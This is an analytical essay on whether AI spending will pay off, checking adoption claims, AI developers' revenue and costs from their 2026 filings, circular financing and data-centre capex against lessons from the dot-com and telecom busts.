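A much gloomier figure became famous in August 2025, when newspapers reported that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects were failing. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. The report relied on people's own accounts of their results, often given only a few months after a pilot began.

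The headline also misrepresented the report's numbers. Of the organisations in the sample, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had adopted one, a success rate of 80%, although the report set a lower standard of success for these. The sample is too small and informal to support precise rates, but it gives no good reason to believe that nearly every pilot fails.

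### Free use and compulsory use

A free chatbot's user count includes people who value it at hundreds of dollars a month and people who value it at almost nothing, so willingness to pay is a stronger test of value. Compulsory use is even harder to interpret. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of all staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Employees under such rules have a reason to open the program every day even if it slows them down.

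Employees' computing use is no better as a measure of benefit. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, which the supplier would see as a twentyfold increase in use. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

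To correct for this, an analyst can look at what people do when they are free to stop. In El Salvador, most users abandoned the Bitcoin app when the bonus ran out. In METR's second experiment, by contrast, many developers turned down paid work or held back tasks to avoid working without AI. They must have valued the tools, although some may simply have found the work more pleasant with AI. The developers in the first trial also liked the tools, and believed they were working faster when the tools were actually slowing them down.

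## Do customers pay? Checking the revenue

Some developers would rather turn down paid work than give up AI, but that does not show how much customers will pay for it. Revenue is more direct evidence of that, although companies in a mania have revenue too. Before relying on a revenue figure, an analyst can check whether it is recognised revenue or a run rate, who the customers are, whether they stay, what it costs to serve them, and whose money those customers are spending. Well-known companies failed these checks in the dot-com years.

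### Sales that brought in little money

Recognised revenue is what a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company that sold $10 million in December has a run rate of $120 million, even if it sold only $40 million in the whole year. Run rates are useful when sales are growing quickly, but no accounting rule defines them, and the company chooses which period to use.

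Recognised revenue can mislead as well. During the telecom boom, network companies often sold each other the right to use similar amounts of optical fibre. Each could book its sale as revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over many years, so both looked more profitable although little net cash had changed hands. In September 2002 the telecom company Qwest announced that it would remove about $950 million of swap revenue from its accounts for 2000 and 2001.

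Websites did much the same with advertising. Two sites could give each other $1 million of advertising space and each report $1 million in sales. From January 2000, American accounting rules let a site count this barter as revenue only if it had recently sold similar space for cash. Homestore, a property-listings site, evaded this rule in 2001 by overpaying its suppliers. The suppliers used the extra money to buy advertising from a media company, which then bought advertising from Homestore. According to American regulators, this inflated Homestore's advertising revenue by about $46 million.

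### Customers who left, and customers who borrowed

Many of Yahoo's advertisers were internet start-ups spending their investors' money. Yahoo broke no accounting rule by counting their spending as revenue, but the start-ups stopped advertising when investors stopped funding them, and Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001.

Pets.com failed the check on costs. In 1999 it sold pet supplies for $5.8 million that had cost it about $13 million, not counting warehouses or television advertising. Investors put about $300 million into the company, including $82.5 million from its share offering in February 2000, and it closed that November.

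An analyst who looked only at net losses would have rejected both Amazon and Pets.com. Amazon lost $1.41 billion in 2000, nearly five times as much as Pets.com ever raised. But it charged about $1.31 for goods that cost it $1, so further growth could eventually pay for its warehouses and software. Repeat customers also placed a growing share of its orders, rising from 46% in late 1996 to 58% a year later. Amazon still needed good timing to survive, since it had borrowed €690 million from bond investors in February 2000, a few weeks before the crash. It made its first quarterly profit, $5 million, at the end of 2001.

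Telecom equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing. By late 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion, or a tenth of its revenue. A supplier can book such a sale immediately, but a loss appears only when the customer fails to repay, perhaps two years later. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that provided wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million.

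Lucent's revenue fell by more than half within two years, far more than its own loans to customers could explain. Many customers had been paying with money from banks and bondholders, who stopped lending at about the same time. An analyst therefore has to look at all the outside money that customers depend on, including funding from investors who aren't their suppliers.

### The first detailed accounts of an AI developer

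Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. An amended filing in November added figures for the third quarter.

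| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 132% | Loss of about $1.67 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | 19% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | 15% |

The first-quarter revenue comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*, and the growth rates come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. The first-quarter loss is the half-year loss of $693 million plus the second-quarter profit.

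Revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. At the second quarter's pace, revenue would double every 2.3 months, and at the third quarter's pace, every 5.4 months. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before, so growth slowed not only because the base was larger.

Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million; without them, growth would have been about 52%. Anthropic partly blames a shortage of computing power, and it told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. This explanation suits Anthropic, but The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company also spent $5 billion in the quarter on expensive short-term computing,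 which it would hardly have done if it were short of customers. TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a less flattering explanation, that rivals' models had become more attractive over the summer.

### Did the run rates hold up?

Until October, outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's run rates. Multiplying its quarterly revenue by four now gives a way to check them.

| Stated run rate | Month | That quarter's revenue × 4 | Difference |
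|---|---|---|---|
| $47 billion | May | $46.2 billion | Run rate about 2% higher |
| Over $65 billion | July | $67.8 billion | Run rate about 4% lower |

Fortune (2026) reported the May figure and Asianet Newsable the July one. Neither figure was badly inflated. May is the middle month of its quarter, so the May run rate should be close to four times that quarter's revenue.

If sales were still growing quickly, revenue in July, the first month of the quarter, should have been well below the quarter's monthly average. A run rate of $65 billion implies July revenue of about $5.42 billion, which leaves $11.54 billion for August and September together. Revenue would then have grown by only about 4% a month within the quarter, although growth of 47% over a quarter averages nearly 14% a month. Most of the rise between the two quarters had therefore probably happened by the end of July. This calculation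 assumes that Anthropic multiplied July's revenue by twelve to get the run rate. If it used only the last days of the month, the result would differ somewhat.

Growth seems to have picked up in the autumn. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that the first prospectus left the run rate blank, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $81 billion from a later filing. That is about 25% above July's figure, or growth of nearly 8% a month. If sales stay at that rate, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $20.3 billion, 19% more than in the third quarter. Matching the third quarter's 47% growth would require revenue of $24.9 billion. Anthropic also warns in the later filing that growth may slow, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

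### Who Anthropic's customers are, and whether they stay

At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. More than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and around 250 at least $10 million.

These counts alone can't confirm most of the revenue. If every customer had spent only the minimum for its group, the total would be about $5.2 billion, against yearly revenue of roughly $35 billion. Revenue also depends heavily on a few buyers. The accounts show that five customers provided about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that Anthropic did not name the five, and that many customers could cut their spending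 at any time because they have no long-term contract.

Without the customers' names, outsiders can't rule out Yahoo's problem. A start-up that resells Claude below cost looks like a good customer until its investors stop funding its losses. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, and it may have to give up such revenue.

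Net revenue retention in the filing is about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. If ten customers spent $1 million each last year and $90 million between them this year, retention is 900%. It is also 900% if five of them left and the other five now spend $18 million each. A very high figure therefore rules out a general collapse in spending, but many customers may still have left. Gross retention, which counts losses and ignores increases, would be a better test of whether customers stay.

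Anthropic's yearly revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period. If both figures cover the same customers and dates, customers who were already buying a year earlier account for about 70% (nine-thirteenths) of current revenue. This is encouraging, because a company that depended on curious newcomers would get a much lower share of its revenue from earlier customers.

However, spending cannot grow ninefold every year, and it can grow faster than the benefit, as it did at the software company that had set out to double its engineers' output. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, similarly doubts that most customers have seen their revenue rise or their costs fall enough to match their spending. A more informative test would be whether last year's customers keep spending at the new level after their finance departments have reviewed the bills.

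### What it costs to serve them

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier it spent about $1.49 per dollar, so these costs have grown much more slowly than revenue. The improvement paused in the summer, as the figure had already fallen to about 55 cents in the first half of the year.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, is the usual measure for a software company. Before the prospectus appeared, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook estimated Anthropic's at about 44%, and thought the company would need around 70% to meet its commitments. The official margin was much better than his estimate, but OnlyCFO explains that it makes an AI developer look more profitable than it is because it leaves out the cost of developing models. Over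 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months. A traditional software company can sell a program for years after writing it, whereas Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales. If half of its research and development spending is counted as a cost of serving customers, the gross margin for the first six months of 2026 is about 55.5%. OnlyCFO chose that share arbitrarily, to show how much the treatment of development costs affects the margin.

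The operating result deducts all research and development, so it avoids the argument. Anthropic's third-quarter loss of $567 million included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion, a margin of 8%. The company's own adjusted margin of 15% also excludes pay in shares, which is harder to justify because staff would presumably want more cash if they received no shares.

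Earlier in October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) had warned readers not to trust claims about AI companies' profits until they came with proper financial documents. The documents did confirm an operating profit for the second quarter, even after counting pay in shares.

Anthropic has also used up little of its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion, so it had used a net $9.4 billion since its founding. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, though interest of over $1 billion probably accounts for part of that. On this check it looks far more like Amazon than Pets.com, although Amazon never had spending commitments close to Anthropic's $895 billion.

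### The $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, roughly three times its revenue. Of this, $94.3 billion came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares under agreed conditions) and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that will become 1% of its shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion. If the company reports the note at its current value, it has to record the $8 billion increase as a loss, because what it owes the investor has grown. It pays out no cash, and the debt disappears when the note turns into shares.

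This loss grows when investors think the company is doing better. It still reflects a real loss to other shareholders, because the noteholders will own part of the company that those shareholders would otherwise have owned. TheZvi suggests treating the notes as if they had already become shares and ignoring the revaluation. This leaves a loss of about $9.7 billion, of which $1.3 billion came from operations. The other $8.4 billion or so also arose outside the operating accounts, so it is irrelevant to whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them.

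### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and is expected to go public in early 2027, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Until then, its figures come from press accounts of investor documents and calls. Anthropic's November filing gives some idea of how reliable such reports are. The press had put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin at 11%. The reported revenue was accurate to within 1%, but the reported margin was four percentage points too low.

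*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects later reports that revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% to $10 billion in the third. The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between those quarters. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar its customers paid in the third quarter, down from about $2.50 in the second.

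OpenAI is growing about as fast as Anthropic, but it spends about twice as much for each dollar of revenue. One likely reason is that so many people use ChatGPT for free. About 100 million customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion, 25% more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Strong growth during the quarter could explain the gap, but the figure needs to be checked against fourth-quarter revenue. The press had earlier reported a run rate of $70 billion. Mills explains that the higher figure was an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its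 own share of some such sales. Both methods comply with accounting rules and give the same profit in dollars.

This difference does not account for Anthropic's lead. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same ratio, 70 to 50, gives $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's $17 billion. Business Today suggests instead that investors got the $70 billion by adding reported growth of 70% to an older figure of $40 billion, in which case the $14 billion is too high.

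### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds the customer that buys its products. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy millions of Nvidia's chips. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". In a similar deal, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion in cloud services from Microsoft, one of its main shareholders.

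Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion in revenue and a $7 billion profit, but in effect it has exchanged chips for shares. This was a good sale if the shares keep their value, but if they become worthless, the chipmaker has reported a profit on chips that it spent $3 billion to make and then gave away. Lucent's loans had the same weakness, but a borrower has to make payments, so trouble shows up sooner with a loan than with shares.

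Anthropic's main suppliers also own part of it. Google and Amazon hold its convertible notes, sell it computing power and offer Claude through their cloud marketplaces. These marketplaces and Microsoft's handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the offering, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The $26 billion would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's computing at the third quarter's rate.

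Sales through a marketplace are not circular if the final customer pays with its own money. Sales to one of the five largest customers could be circular if that customer were also an investor, but nobody can check this while Anthropic keeps their names secret. The suppliers have limited power to steer Anthropic's purchases because strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

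Goswami cites a forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that circular deals could provide up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027. Even if the forecast is right, at least 85% of Nvidia's revenue would come from elsewhere. Losing 15% would hurt shareholders, but it would not mean that the demand for chips had been imaginary.

The estimate leaves out money from investors who sell nothing to AI companies. In the telecom crash, that kind of money mattered more than vendor financing. The developers' accounts roughly show how much of their spending depends on outside money of any kind. In the third quarter, revenue covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs but only 48% of OpenAI's. Goswami repeats a much less favorable breakdown, also attributed to Goldman Sachs, in which OpenAI's revenue and supplier financing together covered only 17% of its operating costs. That breakdown may describe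 an earlier period or a forecast, since even in 2025 revenue alone covered 38%.

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $38.4 billion in the quarter and took in $27 billion. Customers paid for about 70% of that spending, and investors, including suppliers, had to cover the rest. Nearly all of the shortfall was OpenAI's. If investors had refused to fund it, OpenAI would have had to cut its spending by about half, and its suppliers would have lost much of that revenue. Microsoft was especially exposed in 2025, when it received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending.

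## Can revenue repay the investment? Telecom networks and data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic can't sell anything until someone builds the data centres that run their models. The builders spend first and must earn the money back over several years, so they can lose heavily even when demand is real and growing. In the late 1990s internet traffic doubled every year, but many of the companies that had built networks to carry it still went bankrupt.

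### Doubling every 100 days

In 1998 the US Department of Commerce published an estimate from UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. There are 3.65 such periods in a year, so the yearly growth would be:

> 2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6-fold

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic was only about doubling each year. That is 16-fold growth over four years, whereas doubling every 100 days would give about 25,000-fold.

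The claim had been roughly true for a short time. Traffic on the main American networks grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling every year, but people kept repeating the old rate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, as writing that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

WorldCom's own statements gave investors a reason for doubt. *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, an earlier paper by Coffman and Odlyzko, cites an interview in which the executive in charge of WorldCom's internet business said that revenue was about doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices recently, so if customers had been using ten times as much bandwidth, revenue should have grown much faster. Many of UUNET's figures from this period seem to have described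 its network's capacity rather than its traffic.

Builders also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of US long-distance bandwidth. Private data lines used about 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand after four years would be:

> 0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4 times the 1997 level

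Demand grew about fourfold in the four years to the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the length of fibre in the ground fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand. If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold and even these networks would have been too small.

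### The bankruptcies and the cheap fibre

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks in reliance on the traffic claim, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. A widely quoted estimate from 2002 was that only 2.7% of the fibre was lit, meaning connected to working equipment and carrying signals. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the main expense and it makes sense to lay spare strands at the same time. But the builders had borrowed much of the money. Even if demand had doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to grow 125-fold, and a debt at 10% interest nearly doubles in that time if the borrower pays nothing.

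Global Crossing, which had laid cables across the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, then the largest American bankruptcy. WorldCom had also hidden billions of dollars of costs, so overbuilding was not its only problem. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah, now a British member of parliament, recalls working as an engineer at a telecom supplier that failed. The first big sign of trouble came some months before the bankruptcy, when American Express suspended the company's credit cards. She warns that booms stop when financiers are no longer willing to lend.

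The new owners paid so little for the networks that they could make money at prices that had ruined the builders. Investors agreed to buy about 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Cheap capacity later helped online video, cloud computing and Indian companies that served American customers remotely. Much of the original fibre apparently never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market. But companies had often buried empty pipes beside the original fibre, and some companies later pulled the newer fibre through these pipes.

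### How to calculate the revenue a data centre needs

The calculation has four inputs: the capital expenditure (capex), meaning the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips; how long those assets stay useful; the return that investors require; and the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. For each type of asset:

> yearly revenue needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ m

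K is the capex, r is the required return, n is the useful life in years and m is the share of revenue left after running costs. The formula is the one for the yearly payment on a loan, divided by m.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion: $60 billion on chips and other equipment, and $40 billion on buildings and power connections that last 20 years. It needs a 10% annual return, and running costs take half its revenue. If the equipment lasts six years, the company must earn $13.8 billion a year after running costs to cover the equipment and $4.7 billion to cover the buildings and power connections. Earning that total of $18.5 billion requires about $37 billion in annual revenue. If the equipment lasts only three years, the amount needed to cover it rises to $24.1 billion a year, and the required revenue rises to about $58 billion.

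| Required return | Yearly revenue if chips last six years | Yearly revenue if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (investors only get their money back) | $24 billion | $44 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $58 billion |
| 15% | $44 billion | $65 billion |

The margin matters a lot too. If only 40% of revenue is left after running costs, the $37 billion becomes $46 billion.

Each year's spending adds to the revenue a company needs. A company that invests $1 trillion a year for five years, in chips that last six years, needs about $1.85 trillion of revenue in the fifth year to earn a 10% return. If the chips last three years, it needs only slightly more, about $1.92 trillion, because it has already scrapped the chips from the first two years. But it has to earn that revenue with only three years' worth of chips, and the scrapped ones must already have paid for themselves.

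A working chip can reach the end of its useful life if newer chips do the same job so cheaply that the old one no longer earns enough to cover its electricity. Accountants have to estimate that life in advance because they spread the chip's cost over it, a process called depreciation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If it spent $200 billion on infrastructure in the same proportions, $130 billion would go to this equipment. Depreciation would be about $22 billion a year over six years or $43 billion over three, although the company would pay the same cash either way.

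### What analysts think AI has to earn

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) discusses a comparison of several independent estimates. Callum Williams of The Economist compiled it after his own analysis in July found that AI revenue was growing fast but not fast enough. By all of these estimates, companies will need between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of added yearly revenue by 2030, about five to six times the present level. To reach that in four years, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 57% a year.

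Current AI revenue is hard to measure. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, an earlier analysis by Bernstein and Cummings, estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned only $277 billion in revenue from it. It implies AI revenue of about $180 billion for this year, while the later comparison implies about $500 billion, so the two must count revenue differently or cover different companies. Starting from $180 billion, revenue would have to double every year until 2030.

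The method is a more detailed version of the calculation above, with 60% of capex going to equipment that lasts five to six years. If the six companies spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, as forecast, they will need $13.1 trillion of revenue over ten years to break even after the cost of capital. To match the returns on their existing businesses, they will need $18.7 trillion. The lower figure is roughly equal to their total revenue over the past ten years.

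Others have used simpler methods. *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) takes the roughly $750 billion that large cloud companies will spend on data centres in 2026 and doubles it to allow for margins, which gives $1.5 trillion of required revenue over the life of that year's investment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and adds up the projects that developers have planned. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain, and Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, cites one by the bank J.P. Morgan.

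| Estimate | Revenue needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan, 2025 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | 10% return on spending up to 2030 |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Enough computing to meet expected demand |
| Bernstein and Cummings's comparison, 2026 | $2.4 to 3.0 trillion of added yearly revenue by 2030 | Several independent models |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | About $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 | 10% return for the US industry |

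The last figure comes from The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*, which also gives Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of up to about $9 trillion for total US investment from 2025 to 2032. The required annual revenue is therefore about 39% of that investment, close to the 37% in the worked example.

J.P. Morgan's figure is probably so much lower because it leaves out the cost of replacing and running the chips. A 10% return on $6.5 trillion is exactly $650 billion a year, so revenue of that size would be enough only if both costs were zero.

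The other estimates are broadly similar, but they rely on similar capex forecasts and similar assumptions about how long chips last, so they provide less confirmation than independent estimates would. The capex forecasts are also not evidence of demand. Goldman Sachs projects that AI capex will grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion a year, but it derives this from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales, not from a forecast of how much AI people will use.

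The estimates also depend on companies carrying out their plans. If revenue disappoints in 2027, they can build less in 2028 and would then need less revenue by 2030. How much they can cut depends on what they have already borrowed and promised to buy.

### Spending, cash and debt in autumn 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their planned spending for the full year has risen since January.

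| Company | 2026 capex planned in January | 2026 capex planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 to 185 billion | $195 to 205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115 to 135 billion | $135 to 145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720 to 740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

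Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capex. For the four companies together, it fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow had been negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The shortfall grew from $5.9 billion in that quarter to $9.1 billion in the third (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). Part of the shortfall came from a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale, but capex was the main cause.

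These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but outside investors now pay for a growing share. Meta, for example, sold 80% of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data-centre project in Louisiana, to outside investors and will rent the site. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capex at the same four companies and Oracle will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that debt will pay for about 40% of new data-centre investment. Debt often covers a larger share of the cost of the buildings and power supply, 70% to 80%, because the technology companies mostly buy the chips with their own money. If lenders have put up 80% of the cost of a building, a 20% fall in its value wipes out the owners' stake.

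The big technology companies still look much safer than the telecom builders. In January 2026, Ren and Reinicke noted in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* that these companies had less debt relative to their earnings than WorldCom did. They have large profits from advertising, software and shopping, so an AI slump could hurt their shareholders badly without bankrupting the companies. Specialised data-centre owners and model developers have much less protection. The AI build-out is also larger relative to the economy than the telecom build-out was. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put it at 2.8% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, and his September draft at 3.6%, compared with about 0.8% for telecoms from 1996 to 2003.

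Purchase commitments are harder to see than debt. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. That is a little over two years of its total revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments of $895 billion equal about 13 years of its revenue at the same quarter's rate.

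Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly. They would cost about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, though the actual schedule may differ. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $154 billion of revenue a year, nearly twice its October run rate. It could reach that level in only a year or two if growth continues, but if growth stops, it will owe far more than it can pay to the suppliers that built data centres for it.

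### Is the capacity already sold?

Defenders of the spending point out that, unlike most of the fibre in 2002, AI chips are in use. Alphabet has to rent extra capacity from other cloud companies, which it expects to reduce its margins. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to about $31 billion in the third quarter.

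Customers have also ordered far ahead. Google Cloud's backlog of agreed but undelivered sales was $561 billion, and Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of it into revenue within two years. That is an average of at least $154 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $123 billion at the third quarter's rate. Existing contracts alone would support further growth if the customers can pay.

Chip rental prices are a useful check, because a glut should push them down quickly. Amazon cut the price of renting some Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025, which could have been an early sign of a glut. But in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving servers with Nvidia H200 chips by about 15%, to nearly $5 per chip per hour. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter is more recent evidence that capacity was still scarce. Rents for older chips are especially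 informative, since they show whether a chip still earns money in its fourth or fifth year.

High rents and full data centres are good evidence against a glut today, but not against one in 2029, when the chips now on order will be in use. Preselling capacity also helps only if the buyer can pay. Global Crossing had sold a lot of capacity to other telecom companies, which then got into financial trouble at the same time. AI developers are among the largest buyers of computing, and revenue from customers covered only about 70% of what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the third quarter.

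A glut of chips would probably end sooner than the glut of fibre did, because the excess chips would be obsolete within a few years. For the same reason, it would leave less for later users. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the buildings and power connections, which last longer, make up only about a third.

### Storm's case against the build-out

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the investment cannot pay off because customers will not pay enough for the modest services that language models offer, Chinese competition will push prices down, and the cost of running the models is growing faster than revenue. He thinks the chips may be obsolete within two or three years, which would leave companies repaying loans on equipment that no longer earns anything. He also expects shortages of power, workers and electrical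 equipment to delay construction.

Anthropic's accounts show its computing costs growing much more slowly than its revenue, which contradicts the claim that running costs were outrunning revenue, at least for one large developer. The evidence for that claim came from OpenAI. Storm compares the $12.4 billion or more that OpenAI spent on running its models over seven quarters with its revenue of at least $6.8 billion, and concludes that it must have lost about $5.6 billion. But $6.8 billion was a minimum, so the true loss on running the models could have been much smaller.

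In estimating what ordinary customers pay, he also miscalculates 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users as about 4 million subscribers, when it is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, about three times the $3 billion he attributes to all paying ChatGPT users, including businesses.

Storm was too optimistic about OpenAI's total losses. He cites a projection of $35 billion in cumulative losses from 2025 to 2029, but the company's operating losses reported in the press add up to more than that by September 2026.

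Whether a chip earns back its cost depends heavily on the rental price. Storm estimates that an Nvidia H100 costs about $25,000 and can earn between $27,000 and $70,000 in rent over three years if it is nearly always in use. At the lower figure, the owner recovers the price of the chip but has only about $2,000 left for electricity, the building and interest. At the higher figure, the chip could pay for itself even if it became worthless after three years, as Storm fears it will.

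His argument about construction somewhat weakens his prediction of a glut. If builders have to wait seven years for power and equipment, as he thinks they might, they will struggle to overbuild. Companies that borrowed to start those projects would still have to pay interest while they wait.

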